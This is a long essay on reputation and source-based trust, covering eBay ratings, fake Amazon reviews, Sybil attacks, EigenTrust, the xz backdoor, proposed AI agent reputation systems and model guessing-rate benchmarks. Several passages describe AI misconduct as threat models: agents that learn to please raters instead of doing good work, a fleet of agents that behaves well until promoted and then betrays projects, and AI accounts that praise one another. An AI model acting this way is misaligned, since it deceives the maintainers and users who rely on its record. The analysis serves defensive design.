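1. If Tripwell cheats, it gains g now.
2. If customers notice, it loses π in every later quarter. Those losses are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … today, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ).
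3. Customers notice with probability q, so the expected loss is qδπ/(1−δ).

Honesty therefore pays if

g ≤ qδπ/(1−δ)

The condition is the same if Tripwell plans to cheat every quarter until customers notice, because it faces the same choice each time.

Suppose π is $10,000 and δ is 0.95. If customers always notice dishonesty, Tripwell's reputation can deter it when the gain is at most 0.95 × $10,000/0.05 = $190,000. If they notice one time in ten, the limit falls to $19,000. Other complications also reduce it.

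| Situation | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| Customers always notice by the next quarter | 190 |
| As above, but Tripwell has a 20% chance of closing each quarter | 32 |
| Customers notice one time in ten | 19 |
| Customers always notice, but only after ten quarters | 15 per quarter |
| Customers notice one time in ten, and wrongly blame honest work one time in twenty | 5 |

A possible closure makes future profit worth less, so δ falls from 0.95 to 0.76. If Tripwell and its customers knew exactly when it would close, reputation would fail completely. Tripwell would have no reason to be honest in the last quarter, so nobody would trust it then. It would then have no future trust to protect in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler point out that this unravelling needs a known end date. Reputation can still work when customers know only that a firm will close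 someday.

Delays in detecting cheating do more damage than they might seem to, because once Tripwell has cheated and expects customers to find out in ten quarters, it may as well cheat in all ten.

Wrongful blame weakens the incentive to be honest, because an honest operator may lose its customers anyway. If customers blame honest work with probability f, the limit becomes δ(q − f)π/(1 − δ(1 − f)). But reputation can still work when buyers make mistakes. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, analysed markets where people judge products imperfectly even after using them, and found that better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied.

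### Why trustworthy work costs more

Klein and Leffler found that even perfect communication between customers isn't enough to keep firms honest. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, a firm makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers therefore have to pay more than good work costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

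Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise concluded that high-quality goods must sell above cost. In his model, the premium equals the interest rate per period multiplied by what the seller saves by doing the work badly. A discount factor δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3%. If a properly tested piece of software costs $60 to produce and an untested one costs $10, the seller saves $50 by not testing, so the premium is $2.63.

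The $63 price assumes that buyers always discover bad quality after one period. An earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), allows for the chance that they don't. If they discover it one time in ten, the premium is ten times as large, and the software has to sell for about $86. At that price, some buyers will prefer cheap, careless work.

A high price doesn't prove that work is good, though. The seller may simply be inefficient, and buyers rarely know what good work costs.

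### No reputation without verdicts

The first and fourth premises of the argument for source-based trust conflict. Under the first, inspecting content no longer separates good outputs from bad ones. If that were true for everyone and at all times, nobody would ever catch a bad output. The chance of catching one, q, would be zero, and concern for reputation could not deter even the most famous operator from cheating for the smallest gain. Nobody could learn anything from the operator's record either, because nobody could tell which of its past outputs were good.

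The argument can still hold when a recipient can't check an output before deciding whether to rely on it, provided someone can check it later. A company that can't evaluate a patch today may find out next month that the patch crashed a server. An expert who publishes the results can also check work for thousands of people who can't. But somebody still has to inspect enough outputs. In the example with π at 10, if skipping the tests saved Tripwell 50, somebody would have to expose at least 26% of such cases (50/190) to make honesty pay.

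An operator loses customers over a failure only if someone notices it, traces it to the operator and tells others. If people notice half of all failures, trace 40% of those to the operator and report half of the ones they trace, q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

With credence goods such as medical advice, q can be close to zero because patients seldom learn that an answer was wrong. But they notice whether a chatbot is polite, quick and reassuring, so its operator could earn a good reputation for those qualities while spending less on medical accuracy.

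### What a good name was worth on eBay

eBay lets buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. To find out what a good record is worth, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran an experiment with John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards. Swanson had more than 2,000 net positive ratings. He put together pairs of similar lots, and a random device decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. Apart from small differences in layout, the listings gave buyers the same information, and Swanson provided the same service under every name.

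Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when Swanson used his established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. He sold 63% of the lots under that name and 56% under the new ones. The margin of error is wide, from about 1% less to 19% more. Some of the difference may have come from old customers who remembered him, since they placed a larger share of the bids under his established name than under the new ones.

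The researchers then gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings and sold another 35 pairs. The names with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots, and the names without them sold 46%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay.

Buyers had good reason to heed such ratings. In separate eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier neutral or negative rating. But a record can't deter anyone if buyers ignore it. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score beside each listing, which hardly differed between the names. The test was also small, and the negative ratings may have looked suspicious because they came from accounts with no ratings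 of their own.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortacsu followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's sales grew by an average of 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 instead of 163. An earlier version of the study suggests why the postcard test came out differently. According to Resnick and colleagues, it found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003, after the postcard sales.

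Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less harm. The condition for honesty may explain the faster arrival, because a seller who has already lost customers has less future profit to protect and may take less care. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller others have criticised.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before they left, they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped caring about their reputations because they planned to leave, as Klein and Leffler's analysis of a final period would predict. Others may have left because their business was already going badly.

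### Silent customers and bought praise

Ratings also miss many failures. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating and 20% of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one. A seller who satisfies 99 of every 100 buyers will have 99.7% positive ratings. A seller who satisfies only 90 fails ten times as often but will still have 96.9%.

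Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all their sales, so that a sale with no rating lowers the score. In this example, the scores would be 69% and 63%, which are easier to tell apart.

Sellers can also pay for good reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They found about 23 of these groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. A typical reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

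He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 of these products on Amazon. After the sellers began buying reviews, new reviews per week roughly doubled. Average ratings rose but fell back within two to four weeks. Sales also rose, then dropped once the sellers stopped buying reviews.

To test whether the reviews caused the extra sales, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in large numbers. Sellers who bought reviews just before this period got little benefit from the reviews but otherwise behaved like the other sellers. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews significantly improved a product's sales rank.

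After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, including for new products, and the one-star reviewers complained more about quality. This is evidence against the theory that fake reviews help customers because makers of good but unknown products buy most of them to get noticed.

Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but this took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had made the extra sales. Amazon also marked the fake reviews as verified purchases. This was accurate, because the reviewers had bought the products, but it did not make the reviews honest.

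A market for AI agents that relied on customer ratings would have the same weaknesses. A record that combines ratings with independent checks of the work would be harder to buy.

### Whether AI operators have enough to lose

A large AI company has more profit at stake than a small one, but it can also gain more by cheating. If Tripwell had 1,000 times as many customers, both π and the savings from giving every customer a cheaper, worse model would be 1,000 times larger. Size protects customers better against fraud aimed at only a few of them, because a company that earns millions from its reputation has little reason to risk it to steal $500 from one traveller.

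Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, shows that selling many products under one name gives a company more reason to be honest only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. A scandal in one product could reduce sales of all of them, but this threat is probably not enough by itself because a company that expects to lose all its customers may as well cheat on everything at once. If each product earns only just enough to keep the company honest, combining them adds no incentive. A monopoly can earn more than that, which puts extra profit at stake.

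Software also makes it easier for a dishonest firm to expand quickly before customers notice the fraud. Klein and Leffler showed that at an interest rate of 5%, some price will keep a firm honest as long as cheating would not lead it to expand its output more than about 20 times. They thought this was a safe assumption because costs normally rise steeply with such a large expansion. An AI operator can copy its agent at little cost and may be able to serve far more customers within days, although computing power and demand still limit its growth.

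Klein and Leffler also argued that money a firm can't recover, such as what it spends on advertising or an expensive sign with its name on it, works like collateral, because the firm loses the value of that spending if it loses its customers' trust. Assets it can sell don't have this effect. A data centre full of chips may therefore be a weaker guarantee than it looks, since another company could buy or rent the chips.

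Some operators lose nothing from a bad reputation. The anonymous person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had no known business that depended on what the project's members thought. A profitable company may also harm people who were never its customers and so can't take their business elsewhere, like DigiNotar's Iranian victims.

The agent doesn't own the business or share in its profits. Tripwell could train it to seek high ratings, but it might then learn to please the people who rate it instead of doing good work, much as some Amazon sellers bought positive reviews instead of improving their products. An agent's record can still show how well it performs. For that record to improve, the threat of losing business has to influence the people who choose the model, pay for testing and decide when to switch the agent off.

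Much bad AI work comes from mistakes rather than deception. The condition still applies, because an operator can decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes. Here g is the money it saves by not preventing them.

### Liability and bonds

When an operator has too little future profit to protect, legal liability can add to what it stands to lose. If a victim has a probability s of discovering the harm, proving it and collecting damages D, the operator's expected loss rises by sD. Suppose a small operator earns an extra profit of only 1 per quarter. With q at one in ten, the risk to its reputation deters dishonesty that would gain it up to 1.9. Damages of 500, with the same one-in-ten chance of payment, would raise that limit by 50.

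Courts can also raise damages to make up for cases that nobody catches. The penalty from lost reputation can't be raised this way, because an operator can't lose more than its future profit. Lawsuits can also protect people who aren't customers, such as someone an agent has defamed.

But an operator can't pay damages with money it doesn't have, a problem the Dutch government faced after DigiNotar went bankrupt. The operator may also be anonymous or in another country. And some failures are hard to prove. Klein and Leffler use the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that customers can judge more easily than a court, and the tone of a chatbot's replies is similar. Reputation is better suited to these cases, since a dissatisfied customer can leave without proving anything.

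A bond makes it possible to collect a penalty. The operator deposits money with a neutral party before it starts work and loses some or all of it if an investigation finds misconduct. This can work even for a firm that has no reputation yet or is about to close, as long as the neutral party keeps the deposit long enough for failures to come to light.

With a one-in-ten chance of forfeiture, deterring a gain of 50 takes a bond of 500. If the deposit earned no interest, tying it up would cost the operator about 26 per quarter, the same extra profit it would need from customers for reputation alone to deter that gain. Interest on the deposit would lower the cost. However, a capable new company may be unable to raise 500, so a high bond can keep out honest newcomers along with frauds.

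Whoever receives a forfeited bond has a reason to make false accusations. Klein and Leffler note a similar danger in franchising. If a franchiser owns the land the franchisee builds on, the franchisee loses its investment when it is dismissed. This discourages the franchisee from cheating but gives the franchiser an opportunity to cheat. An AI operator and its customer would therefore need an arbiter who gains nothing from either verdict.

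Liability and bonds depend on inspection too, because someone has to show that the work was bad. A large bond on a medical chatbot does little to deter wrong answers if no one discovers them. A regulator or insurer could pay doctors to review a random sample of the chatbot's answers and publish the error rate. That would make both the bond and the operator's reputation more effective, even though most patients still couldn't judge the answers themselves.

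## Reputation when new identities are cheap

A reputation can keep a seller honest only if a seller who cheats can't come back under another name. On much of the internet, a new name is free. Communities can still discourage cheating by treating every newcomer with suspicion, but then honest newcomers are distrusted because other people cheat. An attacker with many names can also use them to praise one another, which makes the record false. A patient attacker may need only one name, building a good record under it before attacking.

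### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large community whose members deal with a random partner each round. Each partner earns 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the record of past play under each name.

Suppose 10% of members leave after each round and newcomers replace them, so the average stay is ten rounds. If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, which makes honesty the better strategy. But if members can change names at will and newcomers are trusted, a cheater can take 2 from a partner, switch to a new name and do it again.

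Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make a new name unpleasant to have. Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. They call this "paying your dues". With 10% turnover, established members have to cheat newcomers in 58.5% of their dealings:

1. A newcomer earns about −0.05 in the first round, instead of 1.
2. An established member earns about 1.06 a round, because some partners are newcomers.
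3. An established member who cheats another one gains 1 but has to start again as a newcomer, which costs 1.11 in the next round.
4. There is a 10% chance of leaving before then, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which cancels the gain.

The average member earns 0.947 a round. A member who stays for ten rounds recovers about half of the dues from later newcomers, while one who leaves after one round recovers nothing.

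Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. Dues would be unnecessary if everyone agreed to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anybody cheated, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone. If a share α of members leaves each round, the loss from dues is α/(2 − α). That is 1% when members stay for 50 rounds on average and 11% when they stay for five, so dues would be a heavy burden on AI agents that operators replace often.

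In practice, newcomers' dues are usually milder than fraud. When two people traded Magic game cards, the one without a reputation had to mail their card first and hope to get the other in return. The lower prices that the postcard dealer John Swanson got under his new eBay names may also have been dues.

### One attacker with many names

Friedman and Resnick assume that the record is accurate. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed how hard that is to guarantee when one party can pose as many. He considered networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it. If one person owns all those computers, that person can destroy every copy.

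Without a central authority, a network can require each supposed participant to complete a task that uses up a computer's capacity, such as solving a mathematical puzzle within a minute. But if an ordinary phone can solve the puzzle in that time, someone with 10,000 times a phone's computing power can pass as 10,000 people. The network also has to test everyone at once, or a single phone could solve the puzzles one after another.

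Vouching doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a community of 60 members accepts anyone whom three members have tested and vouched for. An attacker with one phone can divide the members into 20 groups of three and show each group a different name, one group at a time. All 20 names pass, and any three of them can then vouch for as many more names as the attacker likes.

Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can rule out such attacks in practice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gave no method for ensuring that the authority gives each person only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

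### EigenTrust on four nodes

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina tried to build a reputation system for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake or damaged files. They argued, in an early version of the case for source-based trust, that it is better to identify bad sources than bad files, because a bad source can produce an almost unlimited number of files. Their system still needs people to open the files and report which are fake.

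Each participant divides its trust among those who have served it well. A participant's score is the trust it receives from others, weighted by those participants' scores. Since every score depends on other scores, the software starts with equal ones and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

In a group of four participants, A divides its trust equally between B and C, B between A and C, and C between A and M. M gives all its trust to A. Each starts with 25% of the total score. In the first round, A receives half of B's score, half of C's and all of M's, which makes 50%. C receives 25%, and B and M receive 12.5% each. After many rounds, A has 38%, B 19%, C 29% and M 14%.

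Now M creates a fake participant, F, and the two give all their trust to each other. C once got a good file from M, so it still passes half its score to M in every round. M and F pass none of it back to the others, so they eventually hold all of the score.

Kamvar and colleagues counter this by giving a fixed share of all trust in each round to a few participants known to be honest, such as the network's founders. The table shows the result if A is the only such participant.

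| Participant | No fake | Fake added | Fake added, 20% reserved for A | Fake added, 50% reserved for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 0% | 32% | 58% |
| B | 19% | 0% | 13% | 15% |
| C | 29% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| M and F together | 14% | 100% | 36% | 9% |

With 20% reserved for A, M scores 20% and F 16%. F ranks above B although it has never supplied a file. Creating more fakes would not help M, because they would have to share the same 36%. Reserving 50% for A cuts the pair's share to 9%, but A's score and opinions then dominate the system. If A joined the attackers, the defence would fail. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on choosing participants like A well, and they suggest having very few. In their simulations, the system greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70% of participants conspired.

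### Which scoring rules can resist

According to Traupman's summary, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that every symmetric rule for scoring reputation is open to Sybil attacks. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. An attacker can copy the entire network, ratings included, using fake identities. The copy of the most trusted participant then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. EigenTrust is symmetric unless someone specifies which participants it should trust from the start.

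Asymmetric rules start from one person's own experience. One of them, maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose Nadia trusts Chloe with 5 units, and Chloe trusts M with 2. At most 2 units can flow from Nadia to M through Chloe, whatever M's fakes say about M. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman set out conditions under which asymmetric rules of this general kind are safe.

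Stannat and colleagues consider this standard too weak. If M has 50 fakes, each can also score 2 in Nadia's eyes and ask her for a favour. No fake outranks M, but M collects 50 favours for the work that earned Chloe's trust. A better test counts what all the fakes obtain together.

Asymmetric rules also give up the single public score that makes reputation convenient. Nadia and Chloe may have different scores for the same stranger, and a capable newcomer gets zero from Nadia if nobody in her network knows them. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions, but notes that many systems in use depend on keeping their algorithms secret or avoiding high stakes.

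### The xz backdoor

None of these rules would have stopped the person or group called Jia Tan. xz Utils is a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin maintained it, unpaid, for many years. In late 2021 Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts with almost no history, including "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin was struggling with his health, and Jia Tan was a competent volunteer. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

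In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was disguised as damaged test files, which developers of a compression program have good reason to keep. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On affected systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers. It ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so nobody else could use it.

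Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached mainly test and preview versions of Linux, but it might have spread to many servers within a few more weeks.

The complaining accounts look like a small Sybil attack, but the main deception needed just one identity. Anyone who checked Jia Tan's record in January 2024 would have found two years of real, competent work. The risk of losing that record couldn't deter the attacker, who had built it to carry out the attack and didn't expect to need it afterwards. Requiring dues from newcomers doesn't help much here either, because someone who wants to betray a project will be willing to do its chores first. Freund caught the backdoor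 by examining how the software behaved.

### What AI changes

Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. An AI agent can fix small bugs in many projects at once and doesn't get bored. If one project in a hundred eventually promotes a helpful newcomer to maintainer, an operator with a useful agent in each of 1,000 projects can expect ten promotions. The agents could all behave well until the operator decides otherwise. Maintainers would have trouble noticing the plan because an honest operator's agents would do the same work.

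Sybil attacks also get easier. Creating accounts was always easy to automate, but giving each one a believable history took human effort. A language model can write different comments, reviews and code for each account. If 1,000 agents each praise all the others, they produce 999,000 positive ratings, and they can do real jobs for one another to justify those ratings. Even honest agents may agree only because they run on the same model and share its mistakes.

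A track record is also a weak guide to how an agent built on a language model will behave, because the agent can handle the same task well once and badly the next time. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that books sensible flights to a conference, then the next time books the return for the morning of the last day because that flight was on sale. A long record still gives some idea of how often such errors happen, if the operator hasn't changed the agent in the meantime. Dignum and Dignum list trust and reputation as absent from current agent systems.

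### Proposals for agent reputation

Several groups now want to build reputation systems for agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a permanent ledger that records whether an agent finished each task, on time and within its limits. It notes that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Its alternative is a portfolio of signed credentials, each from a party that vouches for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. This brings back the web of trust, so the credentials are only as reliable as their issuers, and an operator can create its own issuers.

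Graduated authority is the part of their framework best suited to cheap identities. Agents with little trust get spending caps and compulsory oversight, which relax as they prove themselves. This works like dues, and it limits what each fake agent can steal. But if the cap for a new agent is $50, an operator with 1,000 new agents can still take $50,000. A rising cap also doesn't stop an agent that waits until it is trusted before doing harm, as Jia Tan did.

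Tomašev and colleagues also want the system to cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly drops. That would contain a hijacked agent quickly, but it would also let an attacker with many fake accounts shut down a competitor by giving it bad ratings.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record of each agent's performance on each type of task and giving more weight to stricter checks. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Another has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. For a security audit of software that handles $10 million, their system ranks the second agent higher. That seems right, but with only 30 audits, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

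Under the framework Chishti and colleagues propose, new agents would have to deposit money, which they could lose for bad work. The paper leaves open how newcomers should get started and how to stop agents and reviewers from colluding. It suggests assigning reviewers at random, which helps only if most reviewers in the pool are honest. If one operator controls 900 of 1,000 registered reviewers, a random panel of three will belong entirely to that operator 73% of the time. The framework is a concept, and the paper reports no data from real use.

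ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries for agents' identities, for feedback from their clients and for the results of independent checks. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent. Fake clients can inflate an agent's reputation, a risk noted in the standard, so anyone who asks for a summary score must name the clients whose feedback should count. This is an asymmetric rule in Cheng and Friedman's terms, and it leaves each user to find honest clients.

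Feedback under ERC-8004 can include proof that the client paid for the service. But an operator could have its own agents pay one another, losing only the fees. The proof of payment would be accurate, but the feedback would not come from an independent client, as when a seller pays for an Amazon review that is labeled "verified purchase".

### Entry fees and deposits

Charging a fee for each new name is the simplest remedy and, unlike a deposit, requires no arbiter. A $10 fee is a small expense for an honest operator with one agent, but 1,000 fake names would cost $10,000.

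Friedman and Resnick show why no single fee suits everyone. In their model with ten rounds per stay, honest membership in the community is worth 10. Suppose money matters only a hundredth as much to some rich members as to the others. The fee has to be at least 111 to deter rich members from cheating and then buying a new name, because 0.9 × 111/100 is about 1, the gain from cheating once. Ordinary members would stay away, because the fee is far more than the 10 that membership is worth to them.

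The same problem arises with AI agents. A fee high enough to stop a well-funded fraudster or an intelligence service would also keep out students and most volunteers. If the fee were low enough for students and volunteers to afford, it would mainly stop spammers, who earn very little from each fake identity.

### Tying agents to legal names

A registry could instead attach reputation to a legally identified operator, so that an operator's 1,000 agents share one record. Their praise for one another would not improve that record. Shutting down an agent that had behaved badly would not clear the operator's record, and victims would know whom to sue.

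Legal identities are not always scarce, though. Ian Carroll registered his "Stripe, Inc" for $100, and a fraudster could register a new company for each agent. To prevent this, a registry would have to find out which people control each company, which costs more and intrudes more on their privacy. It would also have to deal with forged documents and people who lend their names for money. A government behind an operation like the one against xz could issue genuine identity papers for an invented person.

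Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms for honest reasons, such as avoiding harassment or keeping their hobby from their employer. A project that demanded legal names would lose some of these contributors.

### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick looked for a way to limit names without revealing who holds them. They proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person a single identifier for each community, which the person can't replace. A technique called blind signatures keeps the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. They compare it to signing an envelope with carbon paper inside:

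1. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper.
2. The intermediary checks who the applicant is and that they have not applied before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper transfers the signature to the sheet.
4. The applicant takes out the sheet, which now carries a pseudonym and a valid signature.

The intermediary knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but hasn't seen it. If only one person applied that morning and one new pseudonym appeared at noon, the intermediary could guess the connection, so applicants should wait a random time before using their pseudonyms.

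Ford and Strauss proposed handing out such identifiers at "pseudonym parties". People would attend in person, and if all the parties took place at the same time, nobody could go to two.

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI accounts. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person one credential. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. They would have a different pseudonym on each website, so websites could not combine their records. Their pseudonym on any one website would stay the same, so they could not escape a ban by opening a new account. The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a human in person or to break the cryptography. Claude's attack on HAWK affected a scheme that nobody was using yet, but it gives a little more reason to doubt the second assumption.

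The holder of a personhood credential can let an AI agent do all the work, so the credential doesn't show that a person wrote anything. For agents, its main use would be to cap how many each person can run on a given service. People might sell or rent out their credentials. Someone could buy 1,000 fake identities for $20,000 if enough people would part with theirs for $20 each. If several issuers operate independently, one person may be able to get a credential from each.

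Permanent identifiers also stop people from starting again, including someone who behaved badly at 17 or whom a website banned by mistake. People without identity documents, or who don't trust the issuer, could be shut out. Friedman and Resnick's system makes the permanent identifier optional, but everyone in it treats those without one as likely cheats, so few people could realistically refuse one.

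### Anonymous speech and South Korea

Some people need a disposable name. Friedman and Resnick mention support forums for people with AIDS, who may not want acquaintances to know they have it, and others point to whistleblowers and political dissidents. A dissident may want to drop a name because the police are close to finding out who uses it, and a website can't tell the dissident from a cheat who drops a name to escape a bad reputation. Pseudonymous credentials protect such people only if the cryptography works, the issuer is honest and they never reveal who they are through what they write.

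South Korea tried the stricter approach from 2007, requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, mainly to reduce abuse. According to the country's communications regulator, the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no clear fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites.

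The Korean rule was meant to make people more polite rather than prevent them from having many accounts, so its aim differed from that of a reputation system for AI agents. Personhood credentials would not require websites to store anyone's name, so a similar theft would reveal less. But they could fail in the same way if only some websites required them, because people who disliked the requirement would go elsewhere, as would anyone who wanted to run a thousand fake accounts.

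## How much weight to give source and content together

Even a source with a verified identity and an excellent record sometimes produces bad work. A recipient can use the record to estimate how likely a bad output is, then inspect the output and revise the estimate. Skipping the inspection makes sense only if inspecting would reveal almost nothing, or if the mistakes it would catch would do too little harm to justify the effort. Email providers have combined evidence about source and content for more than twenty years, and they still scan messages from authenticated senders.

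### Bayes' rule in odds form

If 99 of every 100 patches from a programmer are good, the odds that the next one is good are 99 to 1. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the odds after an inspection:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

To combine source and content, a reader can estimate the odds that an output is good from the source's record, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the inspection result. This ratio is the share of good outputs that would give that result, divided by the share of bad outputs that would. If 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones pass a test, a pass has a ratio of 3 and triples the odds that the patch is good.

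In these terms, the first premise of the argument for source-based trust is that the ratio is always close to 1. If it were exactly 1, the source would be the only evidence. At any other ratio, inspecting the content adds information, however good the source is.

### A trusted name and a stranger

Suppose Nadia, the maintainer from the PGP example, knows that 99% of Ben's patches have been good. His latest one adds a binary file that no part of the program seems to use. She guesses that 1% of good patches and 50% of bad ones would contain something like this, so she multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 1/50. They fall from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the patch is bad. Ben may have made an unusual choice, or someone may have taken over his account. His record still matters, because the same file from someone whose patches are good only half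 the time would have about a 2% chance of being in a good patch.

Now a stranger sends a patch. Only 10% of strangers' patches are good, so the odds that this one is good are 1 to 9. Nadia runs a demanding set of tests that 95% of good patches and 0.1% of bad ones pass. The patch passes, and because a good patch is 950 times as likely to pass as a bad one, the odds rise to about 106 to 1. The stranger's tested patch is now slightly more likely to be good than an untested one from Ben.

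| Share of the source's patches that are good | Chance before any test | After passing a weak test (ratio 3) | After passing a strong test (ratio 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.999% |

When a test is weak, the source matters much more than the test result. Even a stranger's patch is fairly safe if it passes a strong test. Proof checkers are extremely strong tests and expert review of research proposals is a weak one, so funders have more reason than mathematicians to consider the author's record.

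### When a check is worth its cost

If Nadia's strong test takes $50 worth of her time and catches nearly every bad patch, it is worth running when the chance of a bad patch multiplied by the damage it would do exceeds $50. The damage would have to exceed $5,000 for Ben's patches ($50/0.01), but only about $56 for a stranger's.

Nadia can therefore accept Ben's spelling corrections without testing them, which is a benefit of trusting the source. But a mistake in the code that handles passwords could easily cost more than $5,000, so she should test Ben's changes to that code despite his record.

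She also needs to check some of his minor patches at random, or she won't notice if his work gets worse. If he sends 200 a year and she checks one in 20, she will inspect ten. If his share of bad patches rises from 1% to 10%, those ten checks would have a 65% chance of catching at least one bad patch.

### What an average hides

Ben's 99% is an average, which can be a poor guide to a single output. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models can't look anything up and are told to answer only if they are confident. The researchers measure how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance. They take the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

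Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, published results for an updated version in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly. Opus answered about 65% correctly, judging by its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

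| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 5% | 17% |
| Right answers, as a share of answers given | 93% | 79% |

Opus knew more than Carbon, but its answers were less trustworthy. By definition, a model answers every question it gets right. Of the questions they didn't get right, Carbon answered about 11% and Opus answered half. Under Bayes' rule, the fact that a model answered therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 for Carbon (1/0.11) and only 2 for Opus (1/0.5), so the same confident sentence is stronger evidence from Carbon than from Opus.

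A model's general ranking is little help here. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis' overall comparison in November 2026 but guessed 59% of the time (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The maker's name is not much better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the updated test, GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time, nine percentage points less than GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, since the questions are deliberately hard and a model with web search would probably do better.

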